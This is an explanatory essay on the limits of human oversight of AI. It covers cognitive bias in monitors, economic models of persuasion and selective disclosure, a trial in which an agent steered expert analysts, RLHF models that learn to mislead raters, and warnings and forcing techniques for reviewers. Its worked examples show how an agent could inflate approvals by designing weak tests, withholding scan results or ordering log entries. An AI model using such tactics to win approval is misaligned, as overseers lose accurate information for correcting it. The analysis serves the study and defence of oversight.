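Most of this evidence is about biases other than the ones an AI's report is most likely to trigger. Of the 17 experiments that Korteling and colleagues reviewed, ten measured confirmation bias and ten the bias blind spot, but only six measured anchoring, one measured framing, and none measured order effects. One of the anchoring results is unreliable because answers to the anchoring questions were not consistent enough with one another. The business students and risk analysts learned about confirmation bias, and the philosophy students learned rules about causes and costs.

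Training by Morewedge and colleagues reduced anchoring, and the effect was still there after 12 weeks. There is no similar evidence for order effects, so nobody knows whether a monitor could learn to correct for the order of a report and still do so a month later. Training against confirmation bias might also help with anchoring and order effects, since looking for evidence against a first impression should weaken the influence of a misleading number or a favourable opening. Neither the study of business students nor the one of risk analysts tested this.

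Confirmation bias matters in oversight, especially for red-teamers, who can apply the lesson about the cake without honey directly to their work. The lesson is less useful to monitors and judges when they can't run their own tests and must rely on what the AI shows them.

### Opponents who adapt

In all of these studies, the misleading material stayed the same after people were trained. For example, nobody redrew the charts in the racing case to mislead trained students who compared them. In oversight, the material can change in response to training, because developers may train the next model on the trained overseers' approvals.

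Remembering their training may not protect reviewers at work if later models hide failures in new ways. For example, a course might teach reviewers to look for failures in the last line of a report, but later models might count a failed test as "skipped". A year later, the reviewers could still get full marks on the original laboratory test while missing as many failures at work as they did before the course.

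Rules about what counts as evidence should be harder to get around than lessons in spotting particular tricks, because they apply however a report is written. A reviewer who has learned to spot one trick is still vulnerable to the next. But if an agent says that its change made a program faster, a reviewer can always ask how fast the program was without the change. Courses for overseers should probably put more weight on such rules, though none of these experiments compared the two approaches against an opponent who adapts.

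A good rule helps only if the person applying it has the right evidence. The business students had both charts and could find the answer by comparing them. A monitor who has learned to make such comparisons may find that the agent left out some of the evidence they need.

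## Can a judge without biases still be misled by the choice of evidence?

An AI that chose which evidence a judge saw could change the verdict even if training had taught the judge to give each piece of evidence exactly the weight it deserves, whatever its order or wording. Economists have studied this problem for decades, using prosecutors and salesmen as examples instead of AIs. They have worked out how much such a person can influence someone who reasons without mistakes, and when the influence fails.

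### Persuading a judge who reasons correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly, and the judge knows all of this.

In an oversight version, an agent writes programs and designs the test that labels each one "safe" or "unsafe". The judge knows how the test works and that 30% of the programs are safe. The judge approves a program if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, which is the right rule when wrong approvals and wrong rejections do equal harm.

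Without a test, the judge would reject everything, and with a perfect test, the judge would approve the 30% that are safe. The agent gets the most approvals from a test that passes every safe program and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 programs, the 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones are then labelled "safe". Bayes' rule gives:

probability of safety after "safe" = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

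The judge therefore approves 60 programs, twice as many as are safe. The agent's test leaves the judge 50% confident that each of these 60 is safe, which is just enough to approve them, and certain that the other 40 are unsafe. Bayes' rule allows this because it only requires the judge's beliefs to average out to the starting figure, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

The test doesn't make the judge right more often. Without it, the judge could reject all 100 programs and be right about 70. With it, the judge is right about the 40 rejected programs and half of the 60 approved ones, which is again 70. The only difference is that the 30 mistakes are now approvals of unsafe programs instead of rejections of safe ones.

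Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a test in advance and can't hide the result. They show that the outcome is the same if the sender can withhold results, as long as the judge knows which test the sender ran and can verify any result the sender shows. They also prove that no other way of communicating would gain the sender more. In this example, therefore, no agent could get a judge who reasons correctly to approve more than 60% of the time, though a biased judge might approve more often.

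That limit equals the share of safe programs divided by the probability of safety the judge requires, so a stricter standard lowers it. If the judge required 0.9, the agent could get at most 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%, of programs approved. About 3 programs in 100 would be unsafe but approved, and the judge would decide the other 97 correctly. So a strict standard can help even when both kinds of error are equally harmful, because it forces the agent to supply a better test. But this only works if the agent expects the judge to stick to the standard.

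### When silence counts as bad news

Research on evidence that already exists reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can be vague about it, but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If the seller gives no number, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well give the true number, a result economists call unravelling.

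*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. By the same reasoning, if a judge knows that an agent has the results of 100 tests and the agent shows only 60 passes, the judge should count the other 40 as failures, since the agent would have shown any further passes.

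This doesn't contradict Kamenica and Gentzkow's result, because the agent in their setting hides nothing and gains by choosing a weak test. A suspicious judge can stop an agent from profiting by hiding a bad result, but still can't know what a better test would have found.

Unravelling also requires evidence the judge can verify. "All tests passed" is only a claim until the judge can open the results. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that people who repeatedly use chatbots come to trust them more because they mistake such claims for verifiable disclosure.

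### When the judge doesn't know what exists

In Milgrom's first result, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which overseers can rarely do. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that managers can keep bad news to themselves if investors think they may not have any news to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that unravelling breaks down when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows.

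For example, suppose 30% of an agent's programs contain a security hole, and the agent has run a perfectly reliable scan on a random half of its programs. It attaches only the clean results. Out of 100 programs, 35 arrive with a clean scan and 65 arrive without one: 50 that were never scanned and 15 that failed. Of those 65, 35 are safe, so the probability that each is safe is 35/65, or about 0.54. A judge who approves programs with at least a 0.5 probability of being safe would approve all 65, including the 15 that failed. If the judge had known which programs the agent had scanned, they could have identified those 15 by their missing results.

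Real people are often less suspicious than this judge. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, at least without repeated feedback. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports another experiment, in which senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

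### Reading four entries out of ten

Order makes no difference to a judge who reads everything and weighs it correctly. Suppose an agent's log has ten independent entries, and the judge starts out thinking the run is as likely to be safe as unsafe. In a safe run, two-thirds of entries are reassuring on average, and in an unsafe run one-third are. Each reassuring entry therefore doubles the odds of safety and each worrying one halves them, and the result is the same in any order. (In the belief-adjustment model, which describes how people actually react, order does matter.)

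This log has four reassuring entries and six worrying ones, so the odds of safety are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. But the judge has time to read only the first four entries, and the agent has put the reassuring ones first.

| What the judge reads and assumes | Probability of safety |
|---|---|
| All ten entries, in any order | 20% |
| Four reassuring entries, assuming the order is arbitrary | 94% |
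| Four reassuring entries, knowing the agent puts these first | 69% |
| Four worrying entries, assuming the order is arbitrary | 6% |

A judge who knows how the agent sorts its logs learns only that this one contains at least four reassuring entries. That is true of 98% of safe runs and 44% of unsafe ones, so 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.44) = 69% of the logs that open this way come from safe runs. The judge has accounted for the sorting correctly, but still approves the run even though the full log would have been evidence that it was unsafe.

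If the judge could choose which entries to open, four would be enough. The reassuring entries come first, so the judge could count them by starting in the middle and narrowing down where they end. Real logs are not this tidy, but the example shows that a judge can gain more from choosing what to read than from reasoning better about what the agent put first.

Milgrom analysed a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data. In his model, the salesman can do no better than report the most favourable items, even though the buyer expects this. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this with 414 students. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow one. In some groups the sender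 could show the receiver one ball, and in others up to three. The sender earned more when the receiver thought the urn was more likely to be red.

When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the probability of red at 0.82 on average, which is correct if the sender always shows what was drawn. When the sender had 50 balls and could show one, an A meant very little, because even a yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time. If senders always showed their best ball, the probability should have stayed close to 0.5, but receivers put it at 0.64. Some senders avoided showing an A when the urn was yellow, so a figure slightly above 0.5 was reasonable. Even allowing for how senders behaved, these receivers' guesses were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

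Farina and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect reasoner would have done with the same senders. These are the correlations between the guess and the truth when senders could show up to three balls:

| Balls the sender could choose from | Perfect reasoner | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With 50 balls, better reasoning could have raised the receivers' score from 0.15 to at most 0.39. The senders' choice of evidence lowered the perfect reasoner's score from 0.73 to 0.39, and training the receivers would not have reversed that. Requiring senders to show three balls would hardly have helped, since they already showed 97% of the number allowed. Letting them show three instead of one helped a lot when they had 10 balls, but not when they had 50. This is a bad sign for overseers who see short extracts from very long logs.

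Some senders did not exploit the receivers. In the group with 50 balls and three to show, 17% of senders tended to show their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. An agent with the same reluctance to mislead would be much easier to oversee, but the judge would need some way of knowing that the agent was reluctant.

### Selective disclosure by AI systems

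Language models can also persuade by choosing which true facts to reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), revealing part of the information was often more persuasive than revealing all or none of it. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, gained more from partial disclosure and adapted what they disclosed, and much stronger models have appeared since.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human approval produces this kind of persuasion by rewarding whatever text makes people believe the model followed its instructions. It points out that even a perfectly rational reader can't recover information that the text doesn't contain. In its data, people who judged compliance from the text did poorly, while records of the model's behaviour were almost perfectly informative. The comparison with Bayesian persuasion is loose, though, because some of the rewarded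 text may persuade only biased raters.

Debate should help, because an opponent can point out what the first AI left out. But honest debaters can often reach the correct verdict by several different arguments, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, a debater can use its choice of argument to convey substantial information about something else while the debate still performs its task acceptably. They reduce the problem by giving the cross-examiner a larger role, and recommend evaluating what transcripts convey as well as whether verdicts are correct.

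Choosing which evidence to show can also help the overseer. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) trained an algorithm to show people extra information only when it was likely to improve their decisions. On standard datasets, this did better than showing everything or nothing. In two user studies, people could do better when the algorithm chose what to show them than when they chose for themselves, though the advantage varied by task. The algorithm was trained to reduce the person's errors, while the agents in the examples above benefit from approval whether or not it is correct.

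### What training can and can't fix

Training could address two of the weaknesses described here: weighing evidence badly, as when a judge is swayed by an anchor or by whatever came last, and failing to suspect omissions. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback, which suggests that practice with feedback might help. Farina and colleagues found that receivers in many groups became more sceptical over 30 rounds, although senders became more selective at the same time.

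In the security scan example, suspicion is useful when it changes the judge's decision. Suppose approval requires a 60% chance that the program is safe. A judge who draws no conclusion from a missing scan puts that chance at 70% and approves the program, while one who suspects the scan was left out puts it at 54% and rejects the program.

But suspicion can't replace the missing evidence. If approving an unsafe program is as harmful as rejecting a safe one, approving every program without a scan result gives the right decision for 70 programs out of 100. Rejecting them all out of suspicion lowers this to 65, because it blocks 35 safe programs to stop 30 unsafe ones. Training could not get the judge above 70 with the same information. A record of which scans the agent ran would raise the figure to 85, because the judge could then reject the 15 programs that failed and approve those the agent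 never scanned. Running the missing scans would raise it to 100.

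## How far do AI systems move expert judgment?

In a 2026 trial, professional analysts chose the option their AI agent argued for in 86% of decisions, although a coin flip had determined which option that was. Unlike the students who guessed at urns, who had no expertise and could not look at the other balls, these analysts had the data and knew how to check it. Other experiments show that AI systems can learn to win approval for wrong answers, and that one open conversation can shift political opinions far more than weeks of covert argument.

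### The coin-flip trial

Anthropic notes in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption with 50 analysts and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for working out what caused a change without an experiment.

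The analysts worked on a case about a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it. Extending the service would be worthwhile if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but the board had not said what it meant by productivity. The analysts had to settle this and three other questions of method before making a recommendation. Each question had two defensible answers, and each answer could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points.

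A separate coin flip for each analyst on each question decided which answer the agent would favour. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, hidden instructions gave the agent its side and told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

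The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), reports how often the analysts went with the agent on each question:

| Question | The two answers | Chose the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity? | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How much should each farm count? | All farms equally, or larger producers more | 90% |
| How should the farms be compared? | By their change over time, or directly with statistical adjustments | 82% |
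| Whose benefit matters? | Farms that signed up, or the whole membership | 81% |

If the agent had made no difference, the analysts would have matched its side about half the time. The 86% therefore includes people who would have chosen that answer anyway. The flip rate removes them by comparing the two results of the coin flip:

flip rate = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing option A when the agent favours B

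To illustrate with the trial's overall figures, suppose 90% of analysts choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 18% do when it favours the alternative. The flip rate is the difference, 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The share choosing the option the agent favoured was 90% in the first group and 82% in the second, an average of 86%.

If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, a flip rate of 72 means that the coin determined 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever way the coin landed, and in about half of those the agent happened to favor that option.

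### Analysts who already had a view

In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many of the analysts probably had no opinion at that point. KIberblick compares this to anchoring. But the agent also gave reasons, so the trial can't separate the effect of going first from the effect of what the agent said.

The agent also changed the minds of people who had spoken before it did, so speaking first can't fully explain its influence. In 38 cases, analysts stated a preference before hearing the agent's. They abandoned it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, a difference Herdağdelen and colleagues put at 53 points. The exact size is uncertain with so few cases, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance.

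One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before opening Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different choice on two of the four questions. The analyst accepted its recommendation in one short line. Forming a view beforehand made the agent's influence easy to see but did not protect this analyst from it.

### From small choices to the recommendation

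The coin flips also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent had no influence on the recommendation, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold. The agent also appeared to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something their own estimate did not support, but this effect was not significant either (p = 0.110). The study had only 50 analysts, so both effects could be real even though neither was significant.

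The weaker result for the recommendation is not very reassuring, because the agent had already influenced the numbers behind it. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%. An analyst who has accepted the first measure will find that the service clears the board's threshold, while one who has accepted the second will not. Once the measure is chosen, there is little left to argue about in the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned on the four earlier questions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

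A monitor who studies an agent's conclusion carefully but accepts its earlier choices without question could be steered the same way. Looking for mistakes wouldn't help, since none of the options was a mistake. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), Turner describes the risk as an analysis that looks sound but depends on choices its author barely considered.

### What the analysts said afterwards

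After the task, the 50 analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to see their conversations with the agent. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15% supports only limited conclusions, because the analysts were asked why an option was better, and someone who has come to agree with an argument will naturally give the argument rather than say where they heard it. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

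The confidence ratings are harder to explain away. On a scale from 0 (the recommendation was no better than a coin toss) to 100 (the analyst would stake their professional reputation on it), analysts who followed the agent on all four questions averaged 71, and those who went against it at least once averaged 73. A manager could not have identified the most heavily influenced analysts by asking who felt unsure. Turner draws a similar conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI.

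### Experience, trust and working without AI

The Chinese site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. This fits the studies of judges and philosophers, but the trial was too small to settle the question. The confidence interval for the flip rate among all 50 analysts spans 23 points. An interval for the difference between the more and less experienced halves would be about twice as wide, so experience could lower the flip rate by 15 or 20 points without the trial detecting it. The analysts' expertise also varied widely. Nine in ten called themselves proficient or expert, but nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and farming was new to them.

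A smaller study suggests that expertise may change how people work with an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a large US company's data-science test for job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less of the test. The test had wrong answers that an expert could catch, while the farm case mostly involved choosing between acceptable ones. Expertise may therefore help people catch an agent's errors without making them much more independent on matters of judgment.

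Another 11 analysts chose to do the farm case without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent. Six of the 11 made errors of method or coding that invalidated their results, as did three of the 50 who used the agent. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the analysts chose their own group, and those who turned down the agent may have been less skilled or less careful to begin with. Still, a developer that took agents away from its analysts to keep their judgment independent might well get worse analyses.

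### Is following a good argument a failure?

Researchers who study overreliance on AI usually count how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. That was impossible here because both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. An analyst who hears a good reason to measure yield per hectare, and knows of none against it, can sensibly agree. The agent openly gave relevant reasons and only the coin flip was secret, so it seems too strong to call the result classic subconscious manipulation, as Alex Imas of Google DeepMind did in a comment quoted by 新智元.

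The analysts also had some reason to trust the agent's view itself. They thought it was the considered opinion of a capable adviser, which would normally be some evidence. They could not have known that it was worthless as evidence because a coin flip had decided it. Moving towards the agent's view was therefore not necessarily a mistake, just as moving towards a plausible anchor is not necessarily one.

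The agent's omissions are a better reason for concern. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In many of these decisions, the analysts apparently never compared the options. Letting the agent decide would have been reasonable if they had compared them and found no reason to prefer either. Leaving out the case for the other option is a form of manipulation, even when the agent argues honestly.

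Some of the questions also weren't for the agent to decide. Whether productivity means output per hectare or output for the money spent depends on what the cooperative's board cares about, so a better statistical argument can't settle it. Turner's own standard is to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. An analyst who meets that standard has done the job, even if they follow the agent every time.

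A board normally takes a signature as evidence that a second person has reviewed the work independently. But if analysts side with the agent 86% of the time, whichever of two equally good options it favours, their agreement is almost no evidence of which option is better. The problem grows when many people use the same model. Without instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Coin flips determined which way the agent pushed each analyst in the trial, but in ordinary use it would tend to push them all the same way. Ten teams could then reach the same conclusion and take this as confirmation, even though their agreement came mostly from the model they shared. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry about such false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

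An agent without a secret assignment might argue less forcefully for its usual choices, so the flip rate in ordinary work could be lower than 72 points. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Late registration gives researchers more room to adjust a plan to the data they have seen, but it could hardly have produced an effect this large. More important for oversight, the analysts were using the agent to help finish a report, and nobody had asked them to check it for bias. A monitor who expects bias may be harder to sway.

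Because no option was wrong, the trial can't show whether the analysts would have followed bad advice. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They wrote difficult questions that the AI would get wrong, and let participants decline to answer. With AI advice available, hardly anyone declined. Participants with AI advice answered correctly about a third as often as those without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors only partly helped. The participants weren't experts in the subjects of the questions, so specialists might do better, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that people follow an AI only when its arguments are good.

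### Systems trained to steer people

The agent in the farm trial was an ordinary product with a few extra instructions. Researchers had already shown what happens when a system learns from experience how to influence people.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices in simple games. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer that network's choices, and tested the adversary on people. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options to earn rewards. The adversary was trained to make them prefer one option, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. It learned to place the other option's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to pick it, so they rarely received those rewards. People chose the adversary's target about 70% of the time.

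In a second game, people had to press a key for some symbols and hold back for others. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it found orders that caused more mistakes. The third was an investment game, in which the adversary played the partner and learned to influence how much money people entrusted to it. None of these adversaries used words, and the games were far simpler than reviewing an agent's work. But the first two show that a system can learn to exploit timing and order without anyone telling it which human weaknesses to look for.

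Ordinary training on human approval can make language models better at convincing people that wrong output is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested models before and after this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long text was right, or whether its program worked. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often and faulty programs about 18 points more often. The researchers had not asked the models to mislead anyone.

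To test whether any training would have had this effect, Wen and colleagues also rewarded question-answering models only for correct answers and programming models only for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering models were not rewarded for explaining themselves well, and people often said they were unsure about the answers as a result. An overseer who goes by how convincing an answer seems can therefore doubt correct answers that come with poor explanations, as well as approve the polished mistakes that the first kind of training produced.

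The people in these experiments had little time, and the models were much weaker than current ones. Developers now use more automatic checks, such as running a program's tests, so some tasks no longer need a human rater. People are left to judge the questions that no test can settle, and the farm trial suggests that an agent's opinion has the most influence on those questions.

Other researchers later trained models specifically to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

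### Open and covert persuasion

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how persuasive AI has become. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experts in this study were the persuaders, so it doesn't show how well experts resist persuasion. In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had 3,160 people use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point.

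But Velez and colleagues also tested a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly, and it moved opinion by 21 points. So their chatbot could persuade people, and the difference must be largely due to how it tried. A conversation devoted to one question lets an AI present its evidence and answer objections. Remarks made during conversations about something else may be too few or too mild to matter, and people may barely notice them.

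The farm trial combined features of both. The agent's assignment was secret, as in the eight-week experiment, but it argued openly for a particular option when the analyst had to choose. Most analysts also had no stated view to defend, while many people have held their opinions on economic policy for years. Any of these differences could help explain why the agent moved the analysts' judgments so much, and no experiment has separated their effects.

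Monitors are mostly in the analysts' position, because they have to decide immediately, usually about work they have never seen before, with the agent's case for approval in front of them. This evidence suggests that a good one-sided argument attached to each request is a bigger worry than a slow campaign to change what overseers believe about AI in general. Someone else can at least read that argument in the log, but not evidence the agent never mentioned.

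## Do warnings, training and deciding first help people who check AI output?

Nobody had warned the analysts in the farm trial that their agent might favor one side. Other researchers have taught people to expect errors from AI, alerted them mid-conversation, or made them answer before seeing the AI's answer. There is little evidence that training or general warnings stop people from accepting wrong advice, and deciding first has had mixed results. The most promising results come from telling people something about the particular advice they are checking.

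### What counts as success

A remedy succeeds if it helps people tell right advice from wrong, but many experiments don't measure whether it does. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 changes to a program are sound and 20 are faulty. A reviewer approves 90% of the sound changes and 70% of the faulty ones. Two courses each cut approval of faulty changes to 50%, one by making the reviewer suspicious of every change and the other by teaching the reviewer to find faults.

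| | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 |
| After the course in suspicion | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66 |
| After the course in finding faults | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

The courses would look equally good in an experiment that used only faulty changes. But the course in suspicion leads reviewers to block 16 more sound changes in order to stop 4 faulty ones. That is worthwhile only if approving a faulty change does more than four times as much harm as blocking a sound one. This may be true when the stakes are high, but then the developer could skip the course and tell reviewers to reject more.

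People can also rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, although giving them information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists put too little weight on the predictions and treated them as independent of their own readings. If both come from the same image, a misleading shadow may cause the same error in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

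Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) likewise found in an online fact-checking experiment that people responded too weakly to AI predictions overall, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment. But the same people put less effort into fact-checking when the AI's predictions were confident.

### Training people to expect errors

In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their evidence predates language models, and an AI that explains its advice in fluent prose might reduce the bias or make it worse.

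*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

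Physicians who received only the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some recommendations with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss in those cases was about 28 percentage points.

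All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have lost more. There was also no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from believing bad advice. The trial does show that a large problem remains after 20 hours of training. A shorter course seems even less promising. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a brief lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance.

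The same research group then tested more specific help for physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups saw six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

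Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Half of the recommendations were right and half were wrong, so a physician who trusted everything less would not have gained much. The trial can't separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings. The ratings are probably more useful, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which three recommendations to doubt.

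The physicians may have improved just by rechecking whatever got a red light, without getting better at judging recommendations themselves. That is still a good result for a hospital if the lights are reliable. But the researchers planted the errors deliberately, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made too. If all four models miss the same error, the light will be green and the physician will get no warning.

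### Deciding first

Deciding first is one of several techniques called cognitive forcing, which interrupt people before they can accept an AI's answer automatically. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such techniques reduced over-reliance on AI better than explanations did, but later results have been less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

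*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) describes a harder test. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. When the AI was 90% reliable, they would have done better by accepting every answer. When all its answers were wrong, they still misclassified about four recordings in ten. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

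Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This did not produce the expected improvement in their performance. In the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, though with so few people the gap may be partly chance. The trial also covered just one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

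One likely reason is that deciding first can only be as useful as the decision. Suppose each recording is either normal or abnormal, and that the physician and the AI make their mistakes independently. A physician who is right 60% of the time on such recordings disagrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The AI will be right in 86% of these disagreements:

0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86

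The physician should therefore give way, and writing down an answer first has changed nothing. It could still help by revealing that the AI has started to fail, since disagreements should then become more common. How visible this is depends on the physician's own skill:

| Physician's accuracy alone | Disagreements when the AI is 90% reliable | When it is 50% reliable | When it is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
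| 60% | 42% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 90% |

If the AI broke down completely, a physician who is right 90% of the time would go from disagreeing with it on about 4 recordings in 20 to disagreeing on 18, which is hard to miss. A physician who is right 60% of the time would go from about 8 disagreements in 20 to 12, and could easily attribute the increase to their own mistakes.

Correct AI advice can hide such differences in skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists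 rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Looking only at results with correct suggestions would have made the three groups seem equally able to check the AI.

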